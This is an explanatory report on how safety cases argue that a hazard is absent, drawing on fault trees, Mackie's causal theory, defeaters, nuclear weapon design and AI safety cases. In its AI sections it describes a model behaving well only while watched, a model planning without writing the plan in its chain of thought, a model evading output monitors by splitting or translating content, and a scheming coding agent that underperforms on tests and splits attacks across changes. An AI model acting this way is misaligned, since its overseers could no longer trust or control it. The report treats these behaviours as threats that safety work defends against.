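# How safety cases argue that a hazard is absent when a capability is removed, restricted or monitored

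## What a safety case is and what it means to call a hazard absent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and defence have long written safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them too. Many safety cases rely on the inference that a hazard will not occur because engineers have removed, restricted or monitored the part or ability of the system that the hazard requires. This inference is often easy to check for a kitchen appliance but much harder to check for an AI model, because training, rather than a designer's drawing, determines what the model's parts do.

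Safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether this works better. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but some critics think they create false assurance because few people can write or review them well.

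The method spread to software and self-driving cars, and then to AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a developer trains one of its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an ideal and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November 2026, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*).

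### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case uses an argument to connect an overall claim, such as "this oven is acceptably safe in a private kitchen", to evidence such as test results, design documents and failure statistics. SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, defines the argument in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a connected series of claims that together establish the overall one. People tend to leave the argument out. Buhl and colleagues insist that neither a collection of test results nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough.

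They also treat the scope as a separate part. In their sketch of a case for an AI system, the scope includes one allowance for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and another for further training. Once the system has used up these allowances, the developer must write a new case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie the claim to "a given context", and ask that the argument be defensible as well as structured.

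Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, called "goals", and parallelograms hold the "strategies", which explain how lower goals together support a higher one. A "solution" refers to a piece of evidence. Adelard, which sells software for drawing these diagrams, gives a hardware reliability report and the design documentation of an interlock as examples. The table below sets out a small invented case for a microwave oven, whose door switch is an interlock that cuts the power when the door opens.

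| Element | Content | Support beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The oven will not expose its user to microwaves while the door is open | The strategy |
| Context | Use in a private kitchen, for ten years | None needed |
| Strategy | Show that the microwaves have one source, and that the source has no power while the door is open | Goals 2, 3 and 4 |
| Goal 2 | The generator is the only part that produces microwaves | Solution: circuit diagram and parts list |
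| Goal 3 | The door switch cuts the generator's power whenever the door opens | Solution: interlock design documentation |
| Goal 4 | The switch goes on working for ten years | Solution: hardware reliability report |
| Assumption | Nobody bypasses the switch | None |

A reviewer who has seen door switches jam knows at once to check Goal 4 and its reliability report. The reviewer can also see that the assumption is stated without support.

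Charles Haddon-Cave described a weakness in this layout after investigating the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. If the top box already states that the aircraft is acceptably safe, the people writing the case look for evidence to support that claim and may stop looking for dangers. Clymer and colleagues share his concern and recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as in a trial.

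### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm. In the oven, the hazard is a generator that runs while the door is open, and the harm is a burn. The hazard can occur without anyone being hurt, for instance if the kitchen is empty. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A low risk therefore does not show that the hazard is absent, because the harm may be trivial or people may rarely stand close enough to suffer it.

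In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization combines likelihood and severity in a standard grid. It has five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely improbable", and five of severity, from "catastrophic" to "negligible". Some of the 25 cells are unacceptable, and the worse the outcome, the less likely it must be. Clymer and colleagues want the same for AI, with outcomes ranging from tens of deaths to humanity's complete loss of power over its affairs.

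They also advise developers to break a vague promise ("the system won't cause a catastrophe") into specific events that must not happen. One of their examples is the file of numbers that makes up the model leaving the company's servers. That event is a hazard as this report uses the word. Nobody has been harmed yet, but the developer can no longer control who runs the model or for what.

### Two meanings of "absent"

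A conventional electric oven has no microwave generator, so the hazard of a generator running with the door open is impossible by design. In a microwave oven with a door switch, the hazard remains possible because switches fail, and the maker can claim only that it is less likely than some agreed limit. In ordinary speech, and sometimes in technical speech, people call the hazard absent in both cases. IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), a guide for designers of nuclear power plants, covers the "practical elimination" of chains of events that could lead to an early or large release of radioactivity. Nuclear engineers count such a chain as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if they can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Confidence matters because an estimate of one in a million gives little assurance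 if the same data would also fit one in a thousand.

For AI, the claim is nearly always about likelihood. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment window is below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". The deployment window is the period for which evaluators have approved the system, and they must reassess the system to extend it. A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

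The 0.1% limit is only an example, and choosing a different limit greatly changes the task. Buhl and colleagues give another example, in which a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. For a one-year deployment window, that limit is 10,000 times stricter. The period also matters, because a system with a risk of exactly 0.1% in each of ten successive windows has a total risk of about 1%. Calling a hazard absent in this sense therefore tells readers very little unless both the limit and the period are given.

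It is also impractical to establish probabilities this small by testing alone. If a developer runs *n* copies of a system and each has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million copies, keeping that chance under 0.1% requires a *p* of about one in a billion. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. Clymer and colleagues consider the formula too naive for a real estimate, partly because developers who catch one failed attempt will tighten their safeguards before the next. But it shows why a developer needs an argument about how the system works or what surrounds it, and cannot rely only on a record of operation without accidents.

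Developers may assign a probability to each box of a GSN diagram and multiply down the branches. The chance that A and B both hold is the chance of B times the chance of A given B. If each of the oven's three lower goals is 99% likely to hold, given the others, all three hold with a probability of about 97%. That leaves a 3% chance that at least one goal is false. The chance of a burn is a different figure, since an oven with a false claim in its safety case may never hurt anyone. To bring the chance of a false goal below 0.1%, the maker needs to be about 99.97% sure of each one, given the others.

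### Removal, restriction and monitoring

A family with a swimming pool and a small child can fill in the pool (removal), put a locked fence around it (restriction), or let the child near the water while an adult watches, ready to jump in (monitoring). The fence depends on its lock, and the adult has to stay alert all afternoon. The filled-in pool needs little further attention, but nobody can swim in it.

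Where these measures belong in an AI safety case depends on the kind of argument they support. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he is a person who does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security service says it is safe (deference).

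- **Inability:** the AI system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The evidence comes mainly from tests of whether it can do dangerous things after training meant to bring them out.
- **Control:** the system could not cause the outcome given the measures around it. This presupposes that nobody steals the model, because a thief could run it without the measures.
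- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the outcome but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Restriction and monitoring are plainly forms of control. Clymer and colleagues also class removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons as control, although it looks like the basis for an inability argument. The developer erases the dangerous facts or filters them out of the training data, then keeps checking whether the model has relearned them and erases them again if it has. Classing this as control seems right, because an inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model for anyone to retrain. Removal can support such an argument only if retraining doesn't restore the lost ability. Clymer and colleagues also rate the strength of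 this kind of removal as moderate at most, since an AI system might get around its safeguards without any special facts, for example by persuading a person to help.

Trustworthiness arguments can also rely on the absence of a capability. A model might behave well only while it expects to be caught misbehaving, and wait for a better chance. A developer could argue that the model lacks the abilities this strategy requires, for example because it does not understand its own situation or cannot reliably tell a real opportunity from a trap. A control argument may also depend on trustworthiness if the monitor is itself an AI model that the developer has to rely on.

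Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability arguments and to move down the list as systems improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities, and from then on the safety case has to rely on a different argument.

### What a trained model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The system in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a trillion of them. The weights start out more or less random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program feeds the model stretches of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights produce grammar, arithmetic, chemistry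 and much else that nobody entered by hand.

Developers choose the overall design, the training data and the measure of error, but they do not write a specification of what each weight does, so an inspector has none to read. Researchers can partly work this out afterwards. They have found groups of internal values that correspond to particular concepts, such as the colour orange, by observing when those values rise and what changes when the values are altered. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged that such methods gave evaluators only a hazy understanding of a model's reasoning.

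The weights can also still be changed. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected dataset, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Someone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model to behave differently.

Some models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text to see what the model is about to do. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that cheats without mentioning it. But the weights produce this text just as they produce the model's other outputs, and a model may be able to carry out a plan that it never wrote down.

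### Components and capabilities

A component is an identifiable part of a system, such as a switch, a module of code or a group of weights. A capability is something the system can do when it or its user tries to do it, regardless of which components produce it. In the oven, only the generator produces microwaves, so a technician who removes the generator also removes the capability.

A capability in a trained model need not correspond to a separate part of the model. One group of weights may serve several capabilities, so removing one capability may damage another. Clymer and colleagues suspect that a developer could not erase the skills a model would use to manipulate people without harming its general reasoning. A capability may also depend on things outside the model. Software that lets a model plan in steps or use other programs has made existing models more capable without changing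 their weights, and a group of AI systems that share their results might do things that none of them could do alone.

An engineer can show that a component is gone by pointing to the design and the empty slot, but a developer who claims that a capability is gone has to show that the system fails at the task even when a competent person tries hard to make it succeed, and that it will keep failing. Clymer and colleagues give an example of how that last condition could fail. A model that cannot help with a biological weapon today might work out the missing steps if it keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

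## Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and the routes to a hazard

The microwave oven's safety case depended on the claim that the generator is the only part that produces microwaves. If there were a second generator behind the control panel, the user could be burned even if the door switch worked. A parts list is enough to check this claim for an oven. In other systems, people often leave the claim out because the argument sounds complete without it.

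A condition is necessary for a hazard if the hazard cannot occur without it. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees the hazard. With H for the hazard and C for whatever the engineers have taken away, compare two arguments:

- H requires C. C is gone. So H will not occur.
- C produces H. C is gone. So H will not occur.

The argument from "requires" is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The argument from "produces" is invalid because something else may also produce H. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a burst water main will also wet it on a dry day.

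Logicians call this mistake "denying the antecedent". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, guard against it in their rules for assessing safety cases. A reviewer who finds that the claims beneath a goal are false may mark the goal only as "unsupported", since it could still be true for some other reason. The reviewer may mark it "false" only where "if" really means "if and only if". For a hazard, this means C must be the only thing that produces it.

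The invalid argument probably persuades people because its conclusion is often true. If a system has only one route to the hazard, C both produces the hazard and is required for it, so either argument gives the right answer. Someone who has spent years repairing kettles, for example, has had little reason to distinguish the two arguments. Everyday speech also blurs the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) observed that people say "Nothing but X will do" when they mean that X is necessary, although the words literally mean only that nothing else is sufficient.

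A demonstration can also mislead because engineers design the test around the route they already know about. When they remove C and repeat the test that used to produce the hazard, the hazard no longer appears, but it could still arise by a route the test doesn't cover.

### Cut sets

Engineers use fault tree analysis to look for the routes to a hazard. They put the hazard at the top of a diagram and list what would cause it. They join the causes with AND if all of them are needed and with OR if any one is enough, then break down each cause in the same way until they reach basic conditions. A cut set is a group of basic conditions that together guarantee the hazard. It is minimal if removing any one condition means the rest no longer guarantee the hazard. Each minimal cut set is one route to the hazard.

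Suppose the hazard is that a harmful protocol, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus, reaches a user of an AI model. This happens if the model answers the user's request (A) and either knows the material from its training (K) or retrieves it with a tool such as web search (R). In symbols:

H = A and (K or R) = (K and A) or (R and A)

The minimal cut sets are {K, A} and {R, A}. The set {K, R, A} also guarantees the hazard, but it is not minimal because it would still do so without K or without R. The table shows what happens when a developer removes different conditions.

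| Conditions removed | {K, A} | {R, A} | Can the protocol still reach a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Broken | Intact | Yes, through the tool |
| R | Intact | Broken | Yes, from the model's own knowledge |
| A | Broken | Broken | No |
| K and R | Broken | Broken | No |

H occurs exactly when every condition in at least one minimal cut set holds. If C belongs to all of these sets, removing it leaves each set one condition short, and H cannot occur. If some set does not contain C, all of its conditions can hold without C, and H then occurs. Removing C therefore eliminates the hazard only if C belongs to every minimal cut set. By the same reasoning, a group of measures eliminates the hazard only if it removes at least one condition from every minimal cut set.

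The derivation assumes that the conditions in a set can hold without C, which is not always true. For example, a model might need part of the knowledge in K to recognise the right page among its search results. Removing K would then disable retrieval as well, and the analyst should redraw the tree with two kinds of knowledge instead of one.

The rule also does not account for the model's usefulness. Removing A is the only single step that ends the hazard, but a model that never answers anyone is useless. In practice, developers narrow A by making the model refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. The safety case then depends on how reliably the model, or a filter around it, can distinguish harmful requests from others.

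### What kind of cause K is

Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions are the same as minimal cut sets, and he used them to explain what people mean when they call something a cause. He imagined a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit, flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler in the right spot were together sufficient for the fire, and the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit would not have been sufficient alone, and it was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one.

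Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Knowing the protocol (K) is insufficient because a model that never answers does not pass it on. K is a necessary part of {K, A} because willingness to answer (A) does not supply the protocol. {K, A} is sufficient for the hazard but unnecessary, because {R, A} would also produce it.

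In this definition, "necessary" means only that the rest of the set would not be enough without K. Mackie noted that another factor may be able to replace such a part, as retrieval can replace knowledge here. A belongs to both cut sets, so the hazard cannot occur without it, but Mackie counts factors like A as INUS conditions too. An investigator can therefore be right to call both K and A causes, but calling them causes does not show that removing A ends the hazard while removing K doesn't.

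### Why "would it have happened without C?" misleads

After an accident, people ask whether it would have happened without C. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of lecture notes, explains the underlying idea that a cause is something without which, in the circumstances, the effect would not have occurred. According to the notes, Mackie immediately had to admit that this account has trouble with overdetermination, where more than one sufficient cause is present.

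Suppose a model knows a protocol and also has a search tool, and it answers a user from its own knowledge. Without that knowledge, it would have looked the protocol up, and without the search tool, it would have answered exactly as it did, so neither seems to have made a difference. An investigator who rules out every factor whose absence would not have changed the outcome will rule out both, although the protocol could not have reached the user without at least one of them. The same problem affects experiments on trained models, in which other parts sometimes take over the work of a part that researchers have disabled.

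The question can also make K look more important than it is. Suppose the model had no search tool on the day of the accident. Without K, the protocol would not have reached the user, so the investigators report that K was necessary, which is true of that day. Mackie calls such a factor "necessary post factum", meaning that it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition that was present on the occasion. But if the developer removes K and a customer connects a search tool a month later, the hazard returns.

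Mackie's example of a factor that is necessary post factum comes from cricket. A team's wicket-keeper, who fields behind the batter and also bats well, is injured during a match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a catch that he would have taken. Either event was enough to lose the match, so the team would still have lost if only one had happened. The injury caused both, and without it the team would have won. In the protocol example, A plays the same role as the injury.

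Mackie also explained why a claim of necessity depends on its setting. He argued that "What causes influenza?" is incomplete because it could be about human beings in general or only about people where the virus is already present. He called the range of cases being considered the causal field. K is necessary for the hazard among deployments without a search tool, but not among all deployments. The context of a safety case that relies on removing K must therefore exclude search tools, and someone must make sure that nobody adds one.

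### Three premises and a check

An argument from removal, restriction or monitoring needs three premises before its conclusion follows:

- **Necessity:** every route to the hazard passes through at least one of the things that the measures act on.
- **Effectiveness:** the measures really work on those things.
- **Persistence:** necessity and effectiveness stay true for as long as the system is in use.

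Suppose a developer filters the protocol out of the training data to remove K, and blocks the model's web access to stop R. If {K, A} and {R, A} are the only minimal cut sets, the necessity premise holds. The effectiveness premise fails if the model can piece the protocol together from ordinary textbooks, or if the block covers web search but the model can still open a link in an email. The persistence premise fails if someone later fine-tunes the model on virology papers. A developer who instead monitors the model's answers is acting on A, and must show that the monitor still catches the protocol when the model writes it in French or splits it into ten harmless-looking pieces.

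The developer also has to check that the measure has not created a new route. One condition for Mackie's fire was the absence of a working sprinkler in the right place. An owner who takes out a leaking sprinkler to prevent a flood supplies that condition, and the fire then needs one fewer condition to start. Removing K could have a similar effect. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses might fail to recognise a disguised request for one, and fetch a protocol that a better-informed model would have refused. Or a developer trying to close the route {K, A} might add a search tool to make up for the help that biologists have lost, which would open the route {R, A}. The necessity premise therefore has to be true of the system after the change, and the engineers have to draw the fault tree for that system.

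### The route nobody listed

Necessity is the hardest of the three premises to support because it covers every route to the hazard, including those that nobody has thought of. People draw up the list of routes, and the diagram does not show whether they missed one. The other two premises are easier to support. An engineer can test effectiveness by asking the model for the protocol or trying to get past the block, and the company can support persistence by keeping a record of changes and repeating its tests.

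Suppose that users can also paste in most of a protocol from elsewhere and ask the model to correct the faulty steps. If D stands for the document the user supplies, the hazard has a third cut set, {D, A}, and removing both K and R no longer prevents it. If the analysts never thought of D, the safety case looks just as good as before. Every box still has evidence, and a reviewer who multiplies the boxes' probabilities gets the same high figure, because the unlisted route has no box. A measure that acted on A would have stopped this route too, which is a reason to put at least one safeguard close to the harm, where unlisted routes may also have to pass.

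Bloomfield and colleagues deal with the problem by making completeness a separate claim. In their example, an electrician argues that a new light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are. This step needs a "sideclaim" that no other cases need checking. A sceptic objects that a part may work today and fail soon afterwards. This leaves both the sideclaim and the top-level claim unsupported until the electrician extends the argument to cover whether the light will keep working.

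Knowing of no other route does not show that the list of routes is complete, though people are often tempted to argue that it does. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) calls this arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by pointing to a lack of evidence that it is false. Its example is a safety case whose writers claim to have found all credible hazards because no evidence exists of any others. The paper makes an exception for arguments that cite a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence. A safety case can therefore offer as evidence that four specialists spent a month searching for other routes, using stated methods, and found none. The strength of that evidence depends on the specialists and the methods.

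Arguing from ignorance is one of 33 fallacies in their list, which has eight categories. They compiled it from five general lists of fallacies after two of them had read three published safety cases and marked the faulty reasoning. Several of the faults concern missing routes. A preliminary study for European air traffic control argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region would be. Both reviewers objected that neither of its two arguments covered aircraft passing from one region's controllers to the next. A cut set may combine conditions from different regions, and an analyst who studies the regions separately will miss it.

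The reviewers thought far better of a safety case for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation for at least ten million years. But they noted that a panel of experts had chosen which scenarios to analyse, and suggested that the case name some of the scenarios the panel rejected and explain why. They also questioned the assumption that future people who might disturb the waste would have roughly today's technology.

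Careful readers do not reliably find the same faults. In nine pages of diagrams about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, the two reviewers found 29 fallacies between them, but judging by their tallies, only four were on both lists. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking an inference that the argument kept repeating. Even so, a company takes a risk if it relies on a single reviewer to notice a missing route.

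Greenwell and colleagues omitted the fallacy of denying the antecedent from their list. They reasoned that engineers can write purely deductive arguments in formal notation and have a machine check them, so such errors are unlikely to appear in safety cases. This seems too optimistic for arguments about removal, which people usually write in prose. "The model no longer knows the protocol, so it cannot pass it on" doesn't look like a formal error. Its missing premise would probably come under their heading for omission of key evidence.

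### Listing doubts and removing them

One way to address the problem of unlisted routes is to systematically list the reasons why the claim might be false, then remove them one at a time. Francis Bacon proposed this way of testing scientific theories in 1620. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) applied it to safety cases in *Eliminative Induction*, and the approach became known as eliminative argumentation. They call a reason for doubt a defeater and distinguish three types, which they illustrate with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

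A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument, such as the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim (Tweety is a penguin). An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence (Tweety is actually a bat). An *undercutting* defeater shows that the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is true (Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so).

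A rebutting defeater for the claim that removing K ends the hazard is that the model can retrieve the protocol with a tool. An undermining defeater is that the developer tested an earlier version of the model. An undercutting defeater is that the analysts have not listed every route. Goodenough and colleagues give an undercutting defeater in their main example, which is about the keypad of a medical device. The designers list three errors that could make a user enter the wrong value: pressing two keys at once, misreading an ambiguous marking, and having a key register twice. They conclude that the keypad will not cause entry errors because they have dealt with all the errors they identified. The defeater is that they may have missed one.

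They measure confidence by counting the doubts an analyst has eliminated. If an analyst has listed six reasons to doubt that the keypad's markings are clear and has eliminated four, confidence is "4|6", read as "four out of six". In their example, the two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical users and that they did not use it in typical conditions. The figure is a count, not a probability, so even 6|6 would mean only that the analyst had eliminated every doubt on the list.

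The count also gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so a company could improve its score by listing weak objections and refuting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and recommends that analysts record how serious each doubt is and why they included or dismissed it, so that reviewers can check their reasoning. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the score than about the doubts that remain, because a decision-maker can read those and judge whether they matter.

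Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to build a positive argument and attach defeaters to its weak points, rather than use a purely eliminative argument. There, the analyst starts from "the system is unsafe" and has to refute every reason that could make it so, because any one would be enough, just as any one cut set is enough for a hazard. In a positive argument, if a reviewer attaches an uninvestigated doubt to a claim, that claim and everything that rests on it become unsupported. The developer can refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same standard to AI, and treats a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

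None of this guarantees that the list of doubts is complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares the search for defeaters in an argument to the search for hazards in a system, and people can overlook items in either. Goodenough and colleagues concede that someone can always raise another doubt, and that analysts stop when they find further doubts no longer credible. Eliminative argumentation does provide a place in the diagram for the doubt "we have missed a route", so somebody has to answer it, and the only good answer is an account of how they searched.

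### A safety case for a coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case, developed as part of a 12-week project, for a coding agent at an invented company called RobotCorp. The company's robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories, and it wants the agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, to help write their code. The agent runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The case concentrates on scheming, in which the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's.

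RobotCorp began with an inability argument that Google DeepMind had published for its own use of the model. According to this argument, an AI system can cause serious harm by scheming only if it has both the stealth of a highly capable human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and the model does not have both. The claim that harm requires both abilities is a necessity premise. For it to be true, every cut set must contain both stealth and awareness, so that the absence of either would break them all. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that nobody had shown this. Safety engineers normally list the hazards and the routes to them before arguing about each one.

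Several of their defeaters describe routes to harm that don't require both stealth and situational awareness. An agent might do harm without being aware of its situation, act faster than its overseers can respond whether or not it is stealthy, or try configurations until one works without understanding any of them. If any of these routes is real, a model could fail every test of stealth or awareness and still be dangerous.

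The team responded by making the case rely less on the inability argument. They kept it as one of three supports for the claim about the robots' code, but expect to drop it from future versions. The other two are checks on the agent's code before it joins the product, and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. Under this design, scheming can cause harm through the code only if the agent writes something harmful, the checks miss it and the physical limits fail. An objection to the inability argument therefore no longer defeats the case, although a single fault that disabled several safeguards at once still could.

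The checks on the code show what removing defeaters involves in practice. The original argument assumed that oversight designed for human employees would work equally well on an AI agent. The team withdrew this assumption because nobody had put a number on it or could test it. In its place they want a target for the share of deliberately planted harmful changes that the checks must catch, given an adversary who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. They then went through ten defeaters that bore on oversight:

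| What the team did | Defeaters |
|---|---|
| Cancelled, because the new argument no longer assumes that a human reviewer can outwit the agent | The agent codes better than any reviewer; it writes more than reviewers can read; it can split an attack over several changes; its own descriptions of its changes can sway reviewers |
| Answered separately | Harm may come before the company can suspend the agent; the agent may become more capable within the three months; its code may already be in robots that customers have bought |
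| Partly cancelled | The check that each change matches an approved requirement cannot show that the requirement was right |
| Left to the physical limits | A missed defect in the code may injure someone |
| Left to the inability argument | The agent may underperform on tests, so that the team sets the standard for the checks too low |

Four of the ten doubts disappeared because the team changed the argument, without anyone showing that those doubts were wrong. This is legitimate if the new argument holds up, but nobody knows yet whether it does, because RobotCorp has not gathered the evidence for the new checks.

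The answers about timing are meant to support the persistence premise. After any change to the model version, the software around it or its permissions, the agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the agent has passed the tests again. Robots that customers already have are harder to deal with, because suspending the agent does not change the code inside them. The company would have to audit that code and, if necessary, recall the robots.

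The case also includes a measure that could open a new route to a hazard. RobotCorp plans to use several checking tools with different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses. If the agent helps to write these tools, they may all share its blind spots, and together they would catch no more than one would alone. The team therefore does not count any tool the agent has worked on towards the required variety.

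Barrett and colleagues changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep funding the development of safeguards and evidence, and they do not claim that the agent is safe to deploy. Only one of the 18 defeaters in their main table no longer needs an answer, because the assumption about oversight that it challenged was withdrawn. In Goodenough and colleagues' notation, that is 1|18. One open doubt is that nobody has explained where the limit of 1 in 10,000 comes from.

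After a group session to find defeaters, the team compared the case with guidance on human insiders from the UK's National Protective Security Authority and found routes that the case had not considered. The agent might exert a harmful influence on employees, help a malicious employee acquire new skills, or give an outside attacker access to RobotCorp's systems. The team had assigned deliberate misuse by people to a separate safety case, and acknowledged that in a real project this division might have led them to study the wrong routes.

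## Removing or isolating a part whose function is known

The engineers who design US nuclear weapons have to show that a bomb will not explode by accident. Their argument needs the same three premises as RobotCorp's, but they start from a better position because people designed every part of the bomb and know what each part does. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts, has published the principles behind its argument.

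### From a removable core to a sealed one

To prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, crews kept the capsule of nuclear material in the first nuclear weapons apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in flight. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. He judges that they carried no risk of a nuclear explosion because the weapons had removable cores.

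In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the nuclear material inside the weapon because nobody can insert a capsule into a missile's warhead during flight, and because sealed weapons are easier to maintain and expose workers to less radiation (Wolfgang, 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). Since the nuclear material was now always in place, engineers could no longer rely on removing it for safety. Instead, they restricted the flow of power by putting switches between the power supply and the parts that set off the bomb's conventional explosive, which compresses the nuclear material.

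Many of these switches had small motors that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft, so a loose wire could operate one. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) counts 25 switches that operated by accident between 1961 and 1981. Other devices responded to the acceleration or air pressure of a falling bomb, but a bomb falling from a damaged aircraft could also trigger them because it falls in much the same way. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

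Engineers had also assumed that a fire would make a weapon harmless, for instance because soldered joints would separate. The effectiveness premise rested on guesses about how damaged parts behave. When a safety group at Sandia tested such assumptions in the late 1960s, circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts forced switches closed.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

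Sandia's engineers responded with three design principles:

- **Isolation:** barriers and locked switches keep energy away from the parts that could use it to set off the weapon.
- **Incompatibility:** the switches unlock only for a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon does not store this signal, and a switch that receives a wrong one locks permanently.
- **Inoperability:** a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate stops working for good before the barriers fail.

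The locked switches are called strong links, and the part that fails early is called the weak link. Donnell combines the principles in the claim that energy stays isolated from the critical parts until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

Detonation through the firing circuit requires energy to reach the critical parts (E) and those parts to work (W). {E, W} is therefore a cut set, and the weapon is safe from this route as long as either condition is absent. No barrier survives every fire, so E may eventually occur. Designers therefore make sure that a critical part, the weak link, stops working before the barrier, the strong link, fails. Wolfgang illustrates this order of failure by comparing the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock.

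Donnell gives an example in which the weak link is a capacitor that fails at 300°F and the strong link fails at 1,100°F:

| Temperature of both parts | Strong link | Weak link | Why the weapon cannot detonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300°F | Blocks energy | Works | Energy cannot get in |
| 300°F to 1,100°F | Blocks energy | Destroyed | Energy cannot get in, and the weapon would not work if it did |
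| Above 1,100°F | May let energy in | Destroyed | The weapon no longer works |

The designers need to know that the weak link will reach 300°F before the strong link reaches 1,100°F, but not how the fire started or how long it will burn. A fire on one side of the weapon might heat the strong link first, so Donnell's example assumes the worst direction. The weak link must also stay broken as it cools, because otherwise a weapon whose strong link had already failed would become dangerous after the fire was out.

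The argument also needs the premise that the hazard cannot occur without the part. Donnell defines a detonation-critical component as one whose loss makes a nuclear detonation impossible, so it must belong to every cut set. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, explains that designers have to check for other routes because energy can reach the detonators from sources other than the weapon's own firing supply, or set off the explosive directly. A capacitor that fails early disables the firing supply, but it does not prevent a crash from setting off the explosive by impact.

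Designers therefore need a separate argument for crashes. One requirement is that the chance of a nuclear detonation be below one in a million if the explosive goes off at a single point. When a B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the explosive in two bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear detonation. According to Donnell, designers in 2011 had no equivalent requirement for accidents that set off the explosive at several points, although they had to evaluate the possibility.

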